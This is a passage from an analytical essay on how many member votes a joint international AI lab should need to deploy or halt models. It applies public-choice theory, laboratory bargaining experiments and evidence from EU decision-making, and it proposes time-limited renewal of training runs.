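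Compensation works better for lost exports than for lost security. A government can't easily buy back its military position after a rival has moved ahead, and a promise of payment may be worth little once the deployment has made the payer much more powerful. Giving all members the model at the same time would reduce some of the military and economic disadvantage, but it would do much less to prevent misuse and could increase the risk of accidents because more people would have access to the model. A high threshold is therefore hard to replace when members vote on releasing a model's weights.

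### Do people choose thresholds that protect minorities?

Buchanan and Tullock's theory assumes that members can choose a suitable threshold before they know which side they will be on. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, tested this with 130 participants in a laboratory in Nuremberg. Each group of five would vote on whether to adopt a project that gave every member either a gain or a loss in euros. Participants saw the possible amounts and their probabilities, and then chose how many of the five votes the project should need. They learned their own gain or loss only after making this choice.

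Each participant chose a threshold for 21 projects, for a total of 2,730 choices. The experimenters then picked three projects for real votes. In each group, one randomly selected member's threshold applied, so everyone had a reason to choose carefully.

One project gave each of five members a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5. If three members gain and two lose, the winners gain €6 in total while the losers lose €10, so a bare majority should not be able to pass the project. The best threshold is four votes. It follows from the formula in Malyshev's model, which depends on the average size of gains and losses but not on how likely they are.

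Participants chose higher thresholds when losses were larger than gains, but they adjusted too little. When the best threshold rose by one vote, the chosen threshold rose by an average of 0.43 votes. They chose the best threshold 34 per cent of the time. Of all choices, 23 per cent gave a minority too little protection, 27 per cent gave it too much, and 16 per cent protected the wrong side, for example by letting a few winners impose large losses on everyone else.

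The next table shows what a group of five could expect to earn per project, in euros, if everybody voted according to their own gain or loss.

| Best threshold | With the best threshold | With the thresholds participants chose | With simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 7.16 | 5.54 | 4.62 |
| 2 votes | 4.71 | 3.61 | 3.77 |
| 3 votes | 2.55 | 1.90 | 2.55 |
| 4 votes | 1.37 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
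| 5 votes | 0.56 | −0.93 | −2.03 |
| All 21 projects | 3.11 | 1.97 | 1.82 |

The bottom row shows that participants' thresholds captured 63 per cent of the possible earnings, only slightly more than the 59 per cent available under simple majority. The row for five votes is the most relevant to a dangerous deployment, because the average loss in those projects was five times the average gain. Simple majority would have cost a group about €2 per project. Participants' own thresholds cut that loss by more than half, but unanimity would have produced a small gain. Participants chose unanimity for these projects 48 per cent of the time.

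Choices that protected the wrong side caused 59 per cent of the lost earnings. Participants also adjusted the threshold in response to probabilities that should not have affected it. When gains and losses were both €2.50, a threshold of three votes was always best, but participants chose 2.4 on average when gains were twice as likely as losses, and 3.7 when losses were twice as likely as gains. The drafters of a lab's treaty could make a similar mistake by setting a low threshold for a harm that is unlikely but very large.

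The interpretation of these results changed between versions of the paper. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017), an early draft, reported a bias towards protecting minorities too little. *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2023), the latest version, finds no significant bias in either direction and traces a large share of the lost earnings to a small group of participants.

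The experiment is better evidence about how people choose thresholds than about how well thresholds protect governments. By the time they voted, participants knew exactly what they stood to gain or lose, and about 85 per cent of their votes matched their own interests. Governments voting on a new model would have to guess how it would affect them. Participants were also guaranteed at least €3 overall, so nobody faced a ruinous loss.

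### People without a vote

Even the best threshold protects only those who have a vote. In a review of *The Calculus of Consent* quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), the political philosophers John Thrasher and Gerald Gaus observe that a unanimous decision may still leave out a minority who did not or could not vote. Buchanan and Tullock's external-cost curve covers only members of the deciding group. For a joint AI lab, it reaches zero when all member governments agree, however much a deployment harms everyone else.

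Released weights can reach every country, so losses could be larger outside the lab than inside it. Member governments might agree more easily when outsiders bear the losses, for instance if a model gave every member a military advantage over a nonmember country. A higher threshold helps outsiders only when some member shares their risks or is willing to vote on their behalf.

The equity that Forethought's plan reserves for countries in good standing could compensate some outsiders for part of their losses, but it would not necessarily let them vote against a deployment. Citizens of member countries are in a similar position if their government votes for a deployment that most of them oppose.

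## What does a higher threshold cost in bargaining and delay?

A higher threshold makes decisions take longer. More members have to agree at once, and each has more reason to hold out, which means withholding a needed vote to get better terms. In the nine-member example, approving a sound deployment takes about a month on average with a threshold of seven, four months with eight, and almost two years under unanimity. Delays that long could use up an AI lab's whole lead over outsiders, although some of the delay may be worthwhile if the lab uses it to work on safety.

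### Why holding out pays near unanimity

Any worthwhile agreement produces a gain, and Buchanan and Tullock trace decision costs to bargaining over how to divide it. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, two people trade apples for coconuts. Many different trades would leave both better off, so each hides how much he wants the deal and tries to keep as much of the gain as possible. Haggling makes sense for each of them, but the pair gains nothing from the effort because whatever one wins, the other loses.

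If a third person joins and all three must agree, each person's consent is still worth the whole gain to the group. But each bears less responsibility if the talks fail, and must anticipate what two others will do instead of one. Buchanan and Tullock expect each person's decision costs to keep rising as the group grows, probably at an increasing rate.

A rule short of unanimity lets the group bargain with others when one member holds out. Suppose 100 people own property near a plot whose owner wants to change its use. If all 100 must consent, the most stubborn can demand nearly everything the change is worth. If protests from 20 per cent of them are needed to block the change, an owner who turns down compensation needs 19 others to protest too, and if they settle, he may end up with nothing. Buchanan and Tullock therefore expect even a stubborn owner to hesitate before refusing an offer.

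Suppose a government in the nine-member example favours a deployment but withholds its vote to get more of the lab's chips. It can block the deployment alone only if the vote must be unanimous. With a threshold of seven, it would need two other governments to withhold their votes too, and either of them might accept a deal first.

The economists Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model this tactic. Members divide a fixed gain over a series of rounds. Before each round, every member may declare that it will reject anything below a minimum share, and each declaration binds with a set probability. A randomly chosen member then proposes a division, and the others vote. Under unanimity there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of members grows. Under any lower threshold, even eight of nine, members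 compete for a place in the winning coalition and agree at once. (This result covers equilibria in which members don't condition their behaviour on past rounds.)

Miettinen and Vanberg see signs of this tactic in a public statement the Turkish president made before Finland and Sweden's expected bid to join NATO. Observers read the statement as an attempt to extract concessions. Governments in a joint AI lab would have similar opportunities, since they can commit themselves to a position by making promises to voters at home. The model also suggests that unanimity does more damage when meetings are far apart, which is a reason for the lab to vote often.

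Members can also gain from seeming hard to please. In *Legislative bargaining with private information*, Piazolo and Vanberg (2025) study three people bargaining over two periods, where each of the two responders privately knows what they would get if the talks failed. The proposer has to offer more for each vote under unanimity, because each responder wants to appear to have a good alternative. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) explain in a working-paper version that the proposer often does best under majority rule by securing one vote immediately, but under unanimity prefers to make an offer that may fail.

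Buchanan and Tullock suggest splitting a large decision into smaller ones, so that people have less to fight over in each one. A lab could vote separately on internal use, a trial with selected customers and a general launch. But the extra votes take time, and a lab can't release a model's weights gradually.

Buchanan and Tullock also expect more haggling in groups whose members differ sharply, because people bargain harder when they don't know what the others want. Members of these groups have the most to fear from being outvoted, so they won't accept anything less than a rule close to unanimity, even though the haggling makes such a rule hard to use. The two conclude that such groups should decide fewer things together. A lab that included rival powers would therefore do well to keep its list of joint decisions short.

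### How long nine members would wait

The wait would grow quickly even if nobody held out. As before, the nine members vote every month on a sound proposal, each with a 70 per cent chance of favouring it. If $p_k$ is the chance of passing in a given month with a threshold of $k$, the expected number of votes until the proposal passes is $1/p_k$. The expected extra wait, compared with passing at the first vote, is

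$$W_k = \frac{1}{p_k} - 1$$

months. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Votes needed ($k$) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing in a given month | 90% | 73% | 46% | 20% | 4% |
| Expected extra wait, in months | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.16 | 4.10 | 23.8 |
| Chance of still waiting after 12 votes | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7% | 61% |

Requiring a seventh vote adds about three weeks to the expected wait, requiring an eighth adds three months, and requiring a ninth adds more than a year and a half.

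These figures leave out strategic hold-outs, so they understate decision costs near unanimity. If bargaining cut each member's chance of voting yes from 0.7 to 0.6, the expected wait would rise from 1.2 months to 3.3 with a threshold of seven, and from about two years to more than eight under unanimity. Lasting objections would also lengthen the wait, since under unanimity the proposal couldn't pass until somebody amended it.

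Supporters can also shorten the wait by changing the proposal, which the example treats as fixed. They can add safeguards, share revenue or narrow the release until enough members agree. Experiments could help determine whether such changes outweigh the effect of hold-outs.

### Requiring votes and founders

Forethought's plan would require two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders to approve a deployment. Buchanan and Tullock analyse a similar arrangement, a parliament with two chambers, in their chapter *The Bicameral Legislature*. They conclude that two chambers have considerably higher decision costs than one using the same voting rule.

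Their main example has 49 voters arranged in a square. Each of the seven columns elects a member of one chamber, and each of the seven rows elects a member of the other. Passing a bill takes four representatives in each chamber, and each representative needs the support of four voters. The smallest coalition that can pass a bill is therefore the 16 voters where four rows cross four columns, each of whom supports a representative in both chambers. If one of them asks for more, the others need two replacements, one in the same row and one in the same column. That voter can therefore hold out for nearly twice what the rest receive.

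To avoid this, coalition-builders also recruit voters who count in only one chamber, which makes the coalition larger. In a 199-by-199 square of 39,601 voters, passing a bill through one chamber takes about 10,000 voters, while passing it through two takes about 17,500. A single chamber would require as many only under a seven-eighths majority rule.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that a second chamber makes it much harder for a minority with strong interests to trade votes and pass bills at other people's expense, while bills on which everyone feels equally strongly pass almost as easily as before. They count this in favour of two chambers. A seven-eighths rule would slow down both kinds of bill. The benefit depends on the chambers representing people differently, though, because otherwise the second adds bargaining and delay but little protection.

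In Forethought's plan, a founder counts towards both conditions, while a government outside the founding group counts only towards the vote share. If a founder holds out, only another founder can replace it among the six required. If three of the nine founders are firmly opposed, all of the other six are needed, so each can hold out as though the rule were unanimity. The United States can always do this because it has 52 per cent of the votes.

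Adding a second condition to a low threshold can slow a lab more than raising the threshold would. In the nine-member example, a threshold of six gives an expected extra wait of 0.37 months. If one particular member must be among the six, as the United States would be, the chance of passing in a given month falls from 73 to 56 per cent and the extra wait rises to 0.77 months. If the vote-share condition also requires the support of a group of outside governments that vote together, with the same 70 per cent chance of agreeing, the extra wait rises to 1.5 months, which is longer than with a plain threshold of seven.

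### Bargaining experiments

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg compared majority and unanimity rule in the laboratory. They divided 48 Oxford students into groups of three to share £20. In each round, the students proposed divisions and voted on them, and the computer picked one proposal to count. If it failed, the money shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again. A proposal needed two votes to pass in half the sessions and all three in the rest.

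Under majority rule, 87 per cent of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70 per cent under unanimity. A failed proposal cost the group £2, so the difference in pass rates was worth about 34p per proposal on average, not counting later rounds. According to the theory, a student who rejected an offer could expect about 30 per cent of the money in the next round. Students rejected offers at that level 48 per cent of the time under majority rule and 64 per cent under unanimity. They were equally likely to accept more generous offers under both rules.

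Unanimity caused this delay, but it also gave students much more protection. In the last ten periods under majority rule, more than three-quarters of proposals left one student with nothing, while under unanimity almost every proposal gave each student at least 30 per cent.

A second experiment confirmed the delay but cast doubt on the explanation. In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) studied 101 students in groups of three or seven. This time the money halved after every failed proposal. The table shows what share of first-round proposals passed, and how often students accepted offers above zero but below an equal share.

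| | Majority, groups of 3 | Unanimity, groups of 3 | Majority, groups of 7 | Unanimity, groups of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed | 88% | 74% | 75% | 67% |
| Low offers that students accepted | 54% | 57% | 51% | 75% |

Unanimity was again slower, although the difference is only weakly significant once the analysis allows for students in the same session influencing one another. Students didn't bargain harder under unanimity, and in the larger groups they accepted low offers more readily, perhaps because each refusal now destroyed half the money. The gap between the two rules was no wider in groups of seven than in groups of three, which goes against Buchanan and Tullock's view that decision costs rise more steeply with the threshold in larger groups.

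Students in the groups of seven also adapted their proposals to the voting rule. If members voted independently and each had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing, a proposal that needed six other members' consent would pass about 12 per cent of the time. The actual rate was 67 per cent, because nearly all the students offered everyone a substantial share. A joint lab can expect proposals to adapt in the same way when it can win over opponents with money or access. The long waits in the nine-member example are more realistic when a government fears a harm that no payment would make up for.

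Neither experiment had a permanently powerful member like the United States. Miller and Vanberg cite an experiment by Kagel and colleagues that gave one of three bargainers a veto. The veto holder got a larger share, and groups took longer to agree than when nobody had a veto.

### The speed of EU law-making

The European Union's Council of Ministers decides some proposals unanimously and others by qualified majority, a form of supermajority. König and Schulz (1997) analysed every proposal for binding EU legislation made between 1984 and 1994. They found that qualified majority voting shortened the time from proposal to decision, while involving the European Parliament lengthened it. The Parliament's effect fits Buchanan and Tullock's prediction that requiring a second body's agreement raises decision costs.

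Studies of this kind must account for proposals still pending when the data end. Schulz and König (2000) criticise an earlier study for dropping them, which removes some of the longest delays and can make a slow rule look faster than it is. Event history analysis avoids the problem by estimating how likely a pending proposal is to reach a decision as time passes.

Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) applied this method to data from 1974 to 1995 and reached a more sceptical conclusion about the 1987 and 1992 reforms, which had extended majority voting. It found that decision-making in the 1970s was far from paralysed and that the reforms "encumbered rather than eased" legislation. Yet Schulz and König report that Golub, too, found decisions were faster under majority rule. Both findings can be right, because the reforms also gave the Parliament a larger role, which may have cancelled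 out the time that majority voting saved.

The data differ as well. König (2008) notes that his work with Schulz covered 5,183 proposals, while Golub's covered 1,141 directives. König and Bräuninger point out that directives are only one type of EU legislation, and König and Schulz had found that directives are slower than the other types.

Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, argue that each EU enlargement slows law-making by making decisions harder to organise. *Business as usual* (2008) finds no significant fall in the amount of legislation as membership grows, only short-term rises and dips around each enlargement. A larger Council could take longer over each proposal and still pass as many by handling more at once. For an AI lab, the time taken over each proposal matters more than the number passed, since a late deployment may be worth much less than one made on time.

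This evidence doesn't reliably show how many months of delay to expect at a joint lab. EU treaties tend to keep unanimity for sensitive subjects such as taxation, which would probably take longer under any rule, so the effect of unanimity itself is hard to isolate. The same problem would arise in a lab that reserved its highest threshold for its most dangerous models.

### The price of a month

A lab whose model is delayed by a month loses the benefits the model would have brought in that time, such as revenue, research results and better defences against cyberattacks. The lab can also lose part of its lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by about four months. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

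The next table combines these estimates with the waiting times above to show how much of the lead is lost, on average, while a sound deployment waits for approval. The figures assume that outsiders keep advancing at the same pace, and they include no further loss once the lead is gone.

| Votes needed ($k$) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of a four-month lead | 3% | 9% | 27% | 60% | 90% |
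| Average loss of a seven-month lead | 2% | 5% | 16% | 46% | 85% |

The loss could be larger, because a rival with a closed model may be much closer behind than the best open-weight developer. It could also be smaller if the lab continues its research while members argue about a release, since the lab would then lose time in the market but keep its technical lead. Delaying internal use of a model that speeds up AI research is more serious because it also delays the lab's next model.

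For cyber defence, the lead is the time defenders have to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download a model of similar ability. With a four-month lead, there is a 42 per cent chance that the lab won't approve a sound deployment in time if the threshold is eight, and an 8 per cent chance if it is seven.

The best threshold depends on how much a month's delay harms a member compared with being outvoted. If a member loses 100 units when the lab deploys a model against its will, raising the threshold from seven votes to eight reduces its expected loss by 7.7 units and adds 2.9 months of waiting. The increase is worthwhile only if the member loses less than 2.6 units per month of delay. Repeating this calculation for each extra vote, counting only sound proposals, gives the best threshold between five and nine.

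| Cost of a month's delay, in units | Under 0.45 | 0.45 to 2.6 | 2.6 to 7.8 | 7.8 to 15.9 | Over 15.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

These results assume that every month of delay has the same cost. If delay adds no further cost once a four-month lead is gone, unanimity is best whenever a month costs less than about 6.5 units, and a threshold of eight is never best. Requiring eight votes already incurs most of the delay cost, so the group may as well require unanimity and give every member the full protection of a veto. But a veto also protects its holder less in this case, because an outsider's model may soon cause the same harm.

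### When waiting pays

A month's delay can also do more good than harm if the lab uses it to test a model or make it safer. In that case, majority rule can lead members to act too soon. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2022) studies bargaining over a gain that may grow if the group waits. In theory, majority rule can lead the group to agree too early, but unanimity never does. The paper's laboratory experiment supports this prediction, though participants under majority rule shared the gain more equally than the theory predicts.

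This could happen in the nine-member example if, again with illustrative numbers, a deployment would bring the members 90 units to share today, or 120 if the lab spends another month on safety work. Each month a randomly chosen member proposes how to divide the gain, so each member can expect one-ninth of 120, or 13.3 units, by waiting. With a threshold of six, today's proposer can win the five other votes it needs for 66.7 units and keep 23.3. This is more than the proposer expects from waiting, so the lab deploys now and the group loses 30 units. With a threshold of seven, the proposer would need six other votes, which would take 80 units and leave it only 10, so it waits.

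In general, the members wait when $k/n$ is greater than today's gain divided by next month's. The smaller the benefit of waiting, the higher the threshold needed to secure it. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* calls the mistake under majority rule "unjustified agreement" and uses "unjustified delay" for a group's failure to agree when waiting brings no gain. Hold-outs cause unjustified delay, so a high threshold reduces the risk of unjustified agreement but increases the risk of unjustified delay.

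Waiting may instead bring evidence about whether to go ahead at all. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) models a group choosing between two options as public evidence about them arrives. At any moment each member can vote for either option or abstain, and the group keeps learning until one option has enough votes. Members differ in patience and in which option they favour.

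Under majority rule, a single very impatient member can end the discussion almost at once. The others know that this member will soon help one side win on little evidence, so those who lean the other way vote for their own option first. A supermajority rule can prevent this rush because one impatient member no longer decides the result. One extremely patient member also cannot keep the group waiting forever, unless the rule is unanimity. In a joint lab, the impatient member could be a government in a hurry to beat a rival.

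Chan and Suen find that most members prefer majority rule to a supermajority if they differ only in patience, or only in which option they favour. Their supermajority also applies to both options, whereas a lab would normally need one only to deploy, and the model would stay unused until the vote passed.

A lab can also use the time to improve its plans. In models of collective search, such as Compte and Jehiel's, a new proposal comes up each period and the group either accepts it or keeps looking. According to Miettinen and Vanberg, Compte and Jehiel find that when proposals differ along a single dimension, unanimity shifts power from the proposer to the members with the most demanding positions. A lab that kept revising its release plan until all nine governments agreed would end up with a plan close to what the most cautious government wanted. Whether that is worth the wait depends on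 whether that government's caution is justified.

Time spent haggling over chips or revenue does not make a model safer. If members want time for tests, a fixed waiting period before every deployment provides it more reliably than a high threshold. In the nine-member example with a threshold of eight, a sound proposal has a 20 per cent chance of passing at the first vote, which leaves no extra time for tests, and a 7 per cent chance of still not having passed after twelve votes.

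## Does a minority that blocks a decision impose costs on others?

A minority that blocks a deployment may harm the other members, depending on what happens while the model stays unused. A minority that blocks a halt harms them more clearly, because the lab continues work that most of its members want to stop. In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, external costs fall to zero under unanimity, where any member can block any proposal. The main objection is that this holds only if nobody suffers when the group fails to act. Later work often keeps the premise. Nguyen starts from it, and Dougherty and colleagues count an external cost only when a proposal passes.

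### Inaction as a choice of policy

The political scientist Douglas Rae argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) that no group can give all its members a right to live only under policies they accept. A law can forbid an act, permit it or require it. One of these policies is always in force, because people are free to do whatever the law neither forbids nor requires. If members disagree about which policy is best, some must live under one they reject. Requiring unanimity for every change protects only those who like the present policy, and lets them hold everyone else to it.

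Rae quotes the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom's remark that "government inaction is as much a choice of policy as government action". The British philosopher Brian Barry had also made a version of the argument in *Political Argument* (1965). He imagined five passengers in a railway compartment with no sign about smoking. If all five must agree to change the rule, one smoker decides for everybody when smoking is allowed by default, and one non-smoker does when it is banned by default.

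The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard made a similar complaint. According to the Mises Institute, he thought that a unanimity rule supports the status quo, whatever it is. Rae writes that under such a rule, he could keep his twenty-seventh fur coat while someone else's sick child went hungry.

In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock use the example of a smoky factory to argue that if no payment scheme would win everyone's consent, even with free bargaining, the harm is "only apparent and not real". Rae rejects this as a mistake in the analysis. Their argument does have the odd result that residents too poor to buy out the factory would suffer no external cost, however bad the smoke was.

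Rae also gives a formula for how often everybody escapes harm. If each of $n$ citizens has an independent chance $p$ of being harmed, the probability that all of them escape is $(1-p)^n$. For 1,000 citizens with a 1 per cent chance each, that is about 0.004 per cent. For nine governments with the same individual risk, it is 91 per cent, so inaction could well be harmless to every member of a small lab. But if each government's risk is one in five, the probability falls to 13 per cent.

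### The hayride

Buchanan and Tullock anticipated part of this objection in chapter 17 of their book, "The Orthodox Model of Majority Rule". They imagine 100 people on a hayride who come to a fork in the road. Seventy-four want to go right and 26 want to go left. Under a 75 per cent rule, the wagon stops until they find a compromise. If any 27 people could choose the road, the wagon would go right at once. A 75 per cent rule is therefore different from rule by a small minority, because the 26 wanted to go left and are stuck at the fork with everyone else.

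If $X$ members out of $N$ can order an action, blocking it takes $(N+1)-X$. When 40 people in a group of 100 can act, 61 must object to stop them. Buchanan and Tullock argue that if blocking counted as ruling, unanimity would be the same as the any-person rule, since one member is decisive under both. A jury that had to be unanimous to convict would then be no different from one in which any single juror could convict. They conclude that the power to act lets members impose external costs, while the power to block only lets them prevent such costs.

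Blocking a decision can do harm, even though it differs from acting. A passenger who urgently needs a doctor on the right-hand road loses a great deal while the wagon stands at the fork. Buchanan and Tullock mention "the costs of inaction", which they say the 26 must bear too. They are less consistent in the chapter's other example, a town that needs a two-thirds majority to repair a road. They say that the majority can harm other residents by taxing them or by leaving their roads in disrepair. Yet they deny that a third of the voters, plus one, impose any additional external cost when they block a repair, although this also leaves a road in disrepair.

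A critic could also put the hayride to a yes-or-no vote on taking the right-hand road, in which case 26 people defeat 74. Buchanan and Tullock admit that this version is harder to refute, but they answer in part that groups rarely face a single yes-or-no question. In another example, three men discuss whether to organise fishing together, and one doesn't like fish. The other two can win his consent with a few cigarettes, or by supporting something he wants. Rae replies that a compromise is another option, and choosing it still rules out the rest. He adds that options can exclude one another even when one side's gain isn't the other's loss, so a proposal may offer gains to everybody and people may still be worse off if it fails.

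The hayride defence also depends on blockers knowing their own interests. In a footnote, Buchanan and Tullock concede that irrational blockers might impose external costs, but they consider this unlikely to matter. If 66 people out of 100 propose a project that would benefit all 100, and the rule requires two-thirds, the project fails only if all 34 others irrationally oppose it, whereas under unanimity one is enough. Dougherty and colleagues find the same weakness in simulations, where high thresholds can block proposals that would benefit some people and harm nobody, because one group of voters misjudges them.

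Suppose each member of the nine-member lab independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a deployment that would benefit all nine. Such mistakes would block the deployment 37 per cent of the time under unanimity, but less than 1 per cent of the time if seven votes were enough to approve it.

### Where the loss belongs

Buchanan and Tullock concede in *The Rule of Unanimity* that when joint action would bring benefits, failing to act is itself "a failure to remove an external cost". They measure costs from the point at which the group has obtained every benefit it could get from acting together, so any benefit it misses counts as a cost.

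External costs can still be zero at unanimity because, when bargaining is costless, a veto never stops an agreement the members could have reached. When bargaining is costly, the agreements that fail count as decision costs. The Monkey Cage's *James Buchanan was committed to basic democratic values* (2017), a defence of Buchanan, likewise lists a lower risk of being blocked among the advantages of easier voting rules.

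For many deployments, the objection therefore changes how a loss is classified but not its size. If eight governments would each gain 10 units from a model and the ninth would lose 30, the eight can pay the ninth and still gain overall. If haggling prevents the deal, the loss counts as a decision cost under the theory.

This way of counting costs fails when the ninth government fears a harm that no payment could make up for. No bargain is then possible, so the theory counts neither an external cost nor a decision cost, even though the other eight governments go without the model. Those eight may have no claim to a gain they never had, but the veto leaves them with real damage if the model would have protected their hospitals from cyberattacks that are already happening.

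Tullock (1975) answered Rae in the same journal with *Comment on Rae's "The Limits of Consensual Decision"*. He argues that markets come close to a Pareto-optimal result, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, whenever their side effects on outsiders are trivial, as he thinks they usually are. If so, a group that does nothing usually leaves little harm in place. He also observes that most redistribution in welfare states moves money between members of the middle class, which weakens the suggestion that majorities would take the fur coat to feed the child. Rae accepts that other voting rules share many of the defects he finds in unanimity. Tullock's point about markets applies less well to a joint AI lab, since governments would set one up because they expected large side effects.

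### Counting both ways of losing

In *Decision Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), Rae had already counted members as losing when a proposal they oppose passes or one they support is blocked. He found that simple majority is the threshold that gives a member the smallest chance of losing. Michael Taylor, another political scientist, proved this the same year, and the result is now called the Rae–Taylor theorem.

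Suppose $j$ of $n$ members support a proposal. If it passes, $n-j$ members lose, and if it fails, $j$ members lose. The number of losers is smallest if the proposal passes when more than half support it and fails when fewer than half do. This holds for every vote, so no other threshold produces fewer losers on average.

In the nine-member example, a member has a 28 per cent chance of being on the losing side of a vote on a sound proposal when five votes are needed to pass it, 39 per cent when seven are needed and 66 per cent under unanimity. If only members who voted against a proposal that passed count as losers, the figures are 24 per cent, 8 per cent and zero.

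The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The group chooses between one proposal and the status quo, and members can't trade votes or pay each other.
- Members vote for what they prefer, and reaching a decision costs nothing.
- All members have the same chance of supporting a proposal, independently of one another. (The reasoning above needs only that a member is equally likely to end up in anyone's position.)
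- Every loss is equally large, and being blocked is as bad as being overruled.

The last assumption is the one in dispute. Let $a$ be a member's loss when the group overrules it and $b$ its loss when the group blocks something it wants. The total loss is $(n-j)a$ if the proposal passes and $jb$ if it fails, so the group should act when the share in favour is at least

$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

This formula has the same form as the threshold in Malyshev's model. If blocking harms nobody, the loss from being blocked, $b$, is zero and the formula gives unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock say. If being overruled and being blocked are equally bad, it gives one half, as in the Rae–Taylor theorem. If being overruled is twice as bad, it gives two-thirds. The formula leaves out decision costs, but it shows that the choice between majority and unanimity depends on how much a blocked decision hurts.

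The economists Dasgupta and Maskin (1998), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule and Rule by Consensus*, find a similar divide when they ask which voting rule meets certain conditions for the widest range of voters' preferences. Simple majority does best when the conditions include neutrality, which means treating all options alike. If they replace neutrality with the condition that a group's choice between two options must not depend on how its members rank a third, unanimity does best. Unanimity fails neutrality because it favours the status quo, so its appeal depends on having a reason to give the status quo that advantage.

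Guttman's *Unanimity and majority rule* (1998) reconsidered *The Calculus of Consent* and, according to Dougherty and colleagues, argued for judging voting thresholds by the Kaldor–Hicks criterion. A change meets this criterion if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. Arrow's *The external costs of voting rules* (1998) is a short note on Guttman, Buchanan and Tullock in the same issue of the journal.

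On the Kaldor–Hicks test, blocking the deployment in which eight governments gain 10 units each and the ninth loses 30 gives up a net gain of 50 units. The test doesn't always favour simple majority, though. If five governments gain 1 unit each and the other four lose 10 each, a majority will approve a deployment that leaves the group 35 units worse off overall.

Buchanan and Tullock would insist that compensation actually be paid, because they refuse to add one person's gains to another's losses. Rae notes that hypothetical compensation comes very close to doing that. In a joint lab, Buchanan and Tullock's refusal protects a government from having its security judged worth less than its partners' profits.

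### When the blocked decision is a halt

Buchanan and Tullock's defence is strongest when a minority blocks a deployment, because the lab then does nothing new to anybody. Supporters lose any benefits the model would have brought them, and rivals may catch up, but things otherwise remain roughly as they were.

A minority that blocks a halt can impose costs on others. Suppose the hayride wagon is already rolling down the right-hand road when 74 of the 100 passengers hear that a bridge ahead may have collapsed. They vote to stop, and the other 26 vote to keep going. If stopping takes 75 votes, the wagon continues towards the bridge. Both sides were disappointed at the fork, but here the 26 get what they want and the 74 bear a risk they voted against.

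The harm from a blocked halt can be counted as an external cost without Rae's argument. Continuing to train or deploy a model is an action, and the lab takes it against the will of the members who voted to stop, so their losses come from the group's own conduct. If a halt needs unanimity, a single government can keep the work going, which amounts to an any-person rule for continuing. External costs are then highest under unanimity, even though that rule was supposed to remove them.

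Rae cites an example of this kind from Alexander Hamilton, who co-wrote the *Federalist* essays on the US Constitution. Hamilton imagined a country that needs to make peace while its ally wants the war to continue. If peace requires more than a majority, the ally can more easily use bribes to "tie up the hands of government from making peace". A foreign government or company that profits from a joint lab's work could likewise bribe members to block a halt. If a halt took seven of nine votes, it would need to win over only three members.

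Buchanan and Tullock have a reply to those who dislike an existing arrangement. They say the members accepted the rules, so the established order is ruling, not the minority that benefits from it. They compare the members to players, who can withdraw from a game if someone tries to bend the rules. But a government that withdraws from the lab is still exposed to the lab's model. It may also have approved a training run before anyone knew the model would be dangerous. Buchanan and Tullock also hold that members' consent to the basic rules must be continuous, which is hard to reconcile with treating one approval as permission to carry on indefinitely.

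Halting can also hurt members. If a country's hospitals rely on a model that the lab switches off, and its government opposed the halt, that government bears an external cost. So the formula above still applies to a halt, but $b$ is now the harm from letting a dangerous activity continue, which can be much larger than the harm from not deploying a useful model.

### Making continuation the decision

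The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, whose work influenced Buchanan, proposed a voting rule for public spending in 1896. As Rae reads him, spending needs unanimous consent both to increase and to stay at its present level, so one refusal is enough to end it. Rae mentions Landgrebe, an Indiana congressman who claimed to have voted against every non-military appropriation in one Congress. Under a strict version of Wicksell's rule, he alone could have ended all of them.

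A joint lab could borrow the principle without requiring unanimity. It would approve each training run or deployment for a fixed period, say 90 days, and the work would stop unless enough members voted to renew it. Members who wanted a halt would no longer need a majority, only enough members to block renewal. By Buchanan and Tullock's formula for blocking, if renewal takes six of nine votes, four members can stop the work by voting against it or staying away, and if renewal takes seven votes, three can.

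Under Forethought's plan, probably only the United States could win a vote to halt training. If training had to be renewed under the voting rule for deployments, any four founders could stop it, and the United States still could.

Letting a small group refuse renewal would not produce contradictory orders, the usual objection to thresholds below one half. If four members stopped a run, another four could not restart it, because that would take six. Dougherty and colleagues give a real example of a low threshold that works in only one direction. Four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can agree to hear a case, and the other five can't reverse that decision.

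The lab would need to require renewal only for its own activities. Rae contrasts Wicksell with John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century American politician who wanted his region to be able to block new federal policies and escape existing ones. A government with Calhoun's kind of veto could cancel the lab's safety rules, whereas under a renewal rule modelled on Wicksell's it could only stop work. The 30-day emergency limits in the MIRI draft treaty differ because it is the restrictions that must be renewed.

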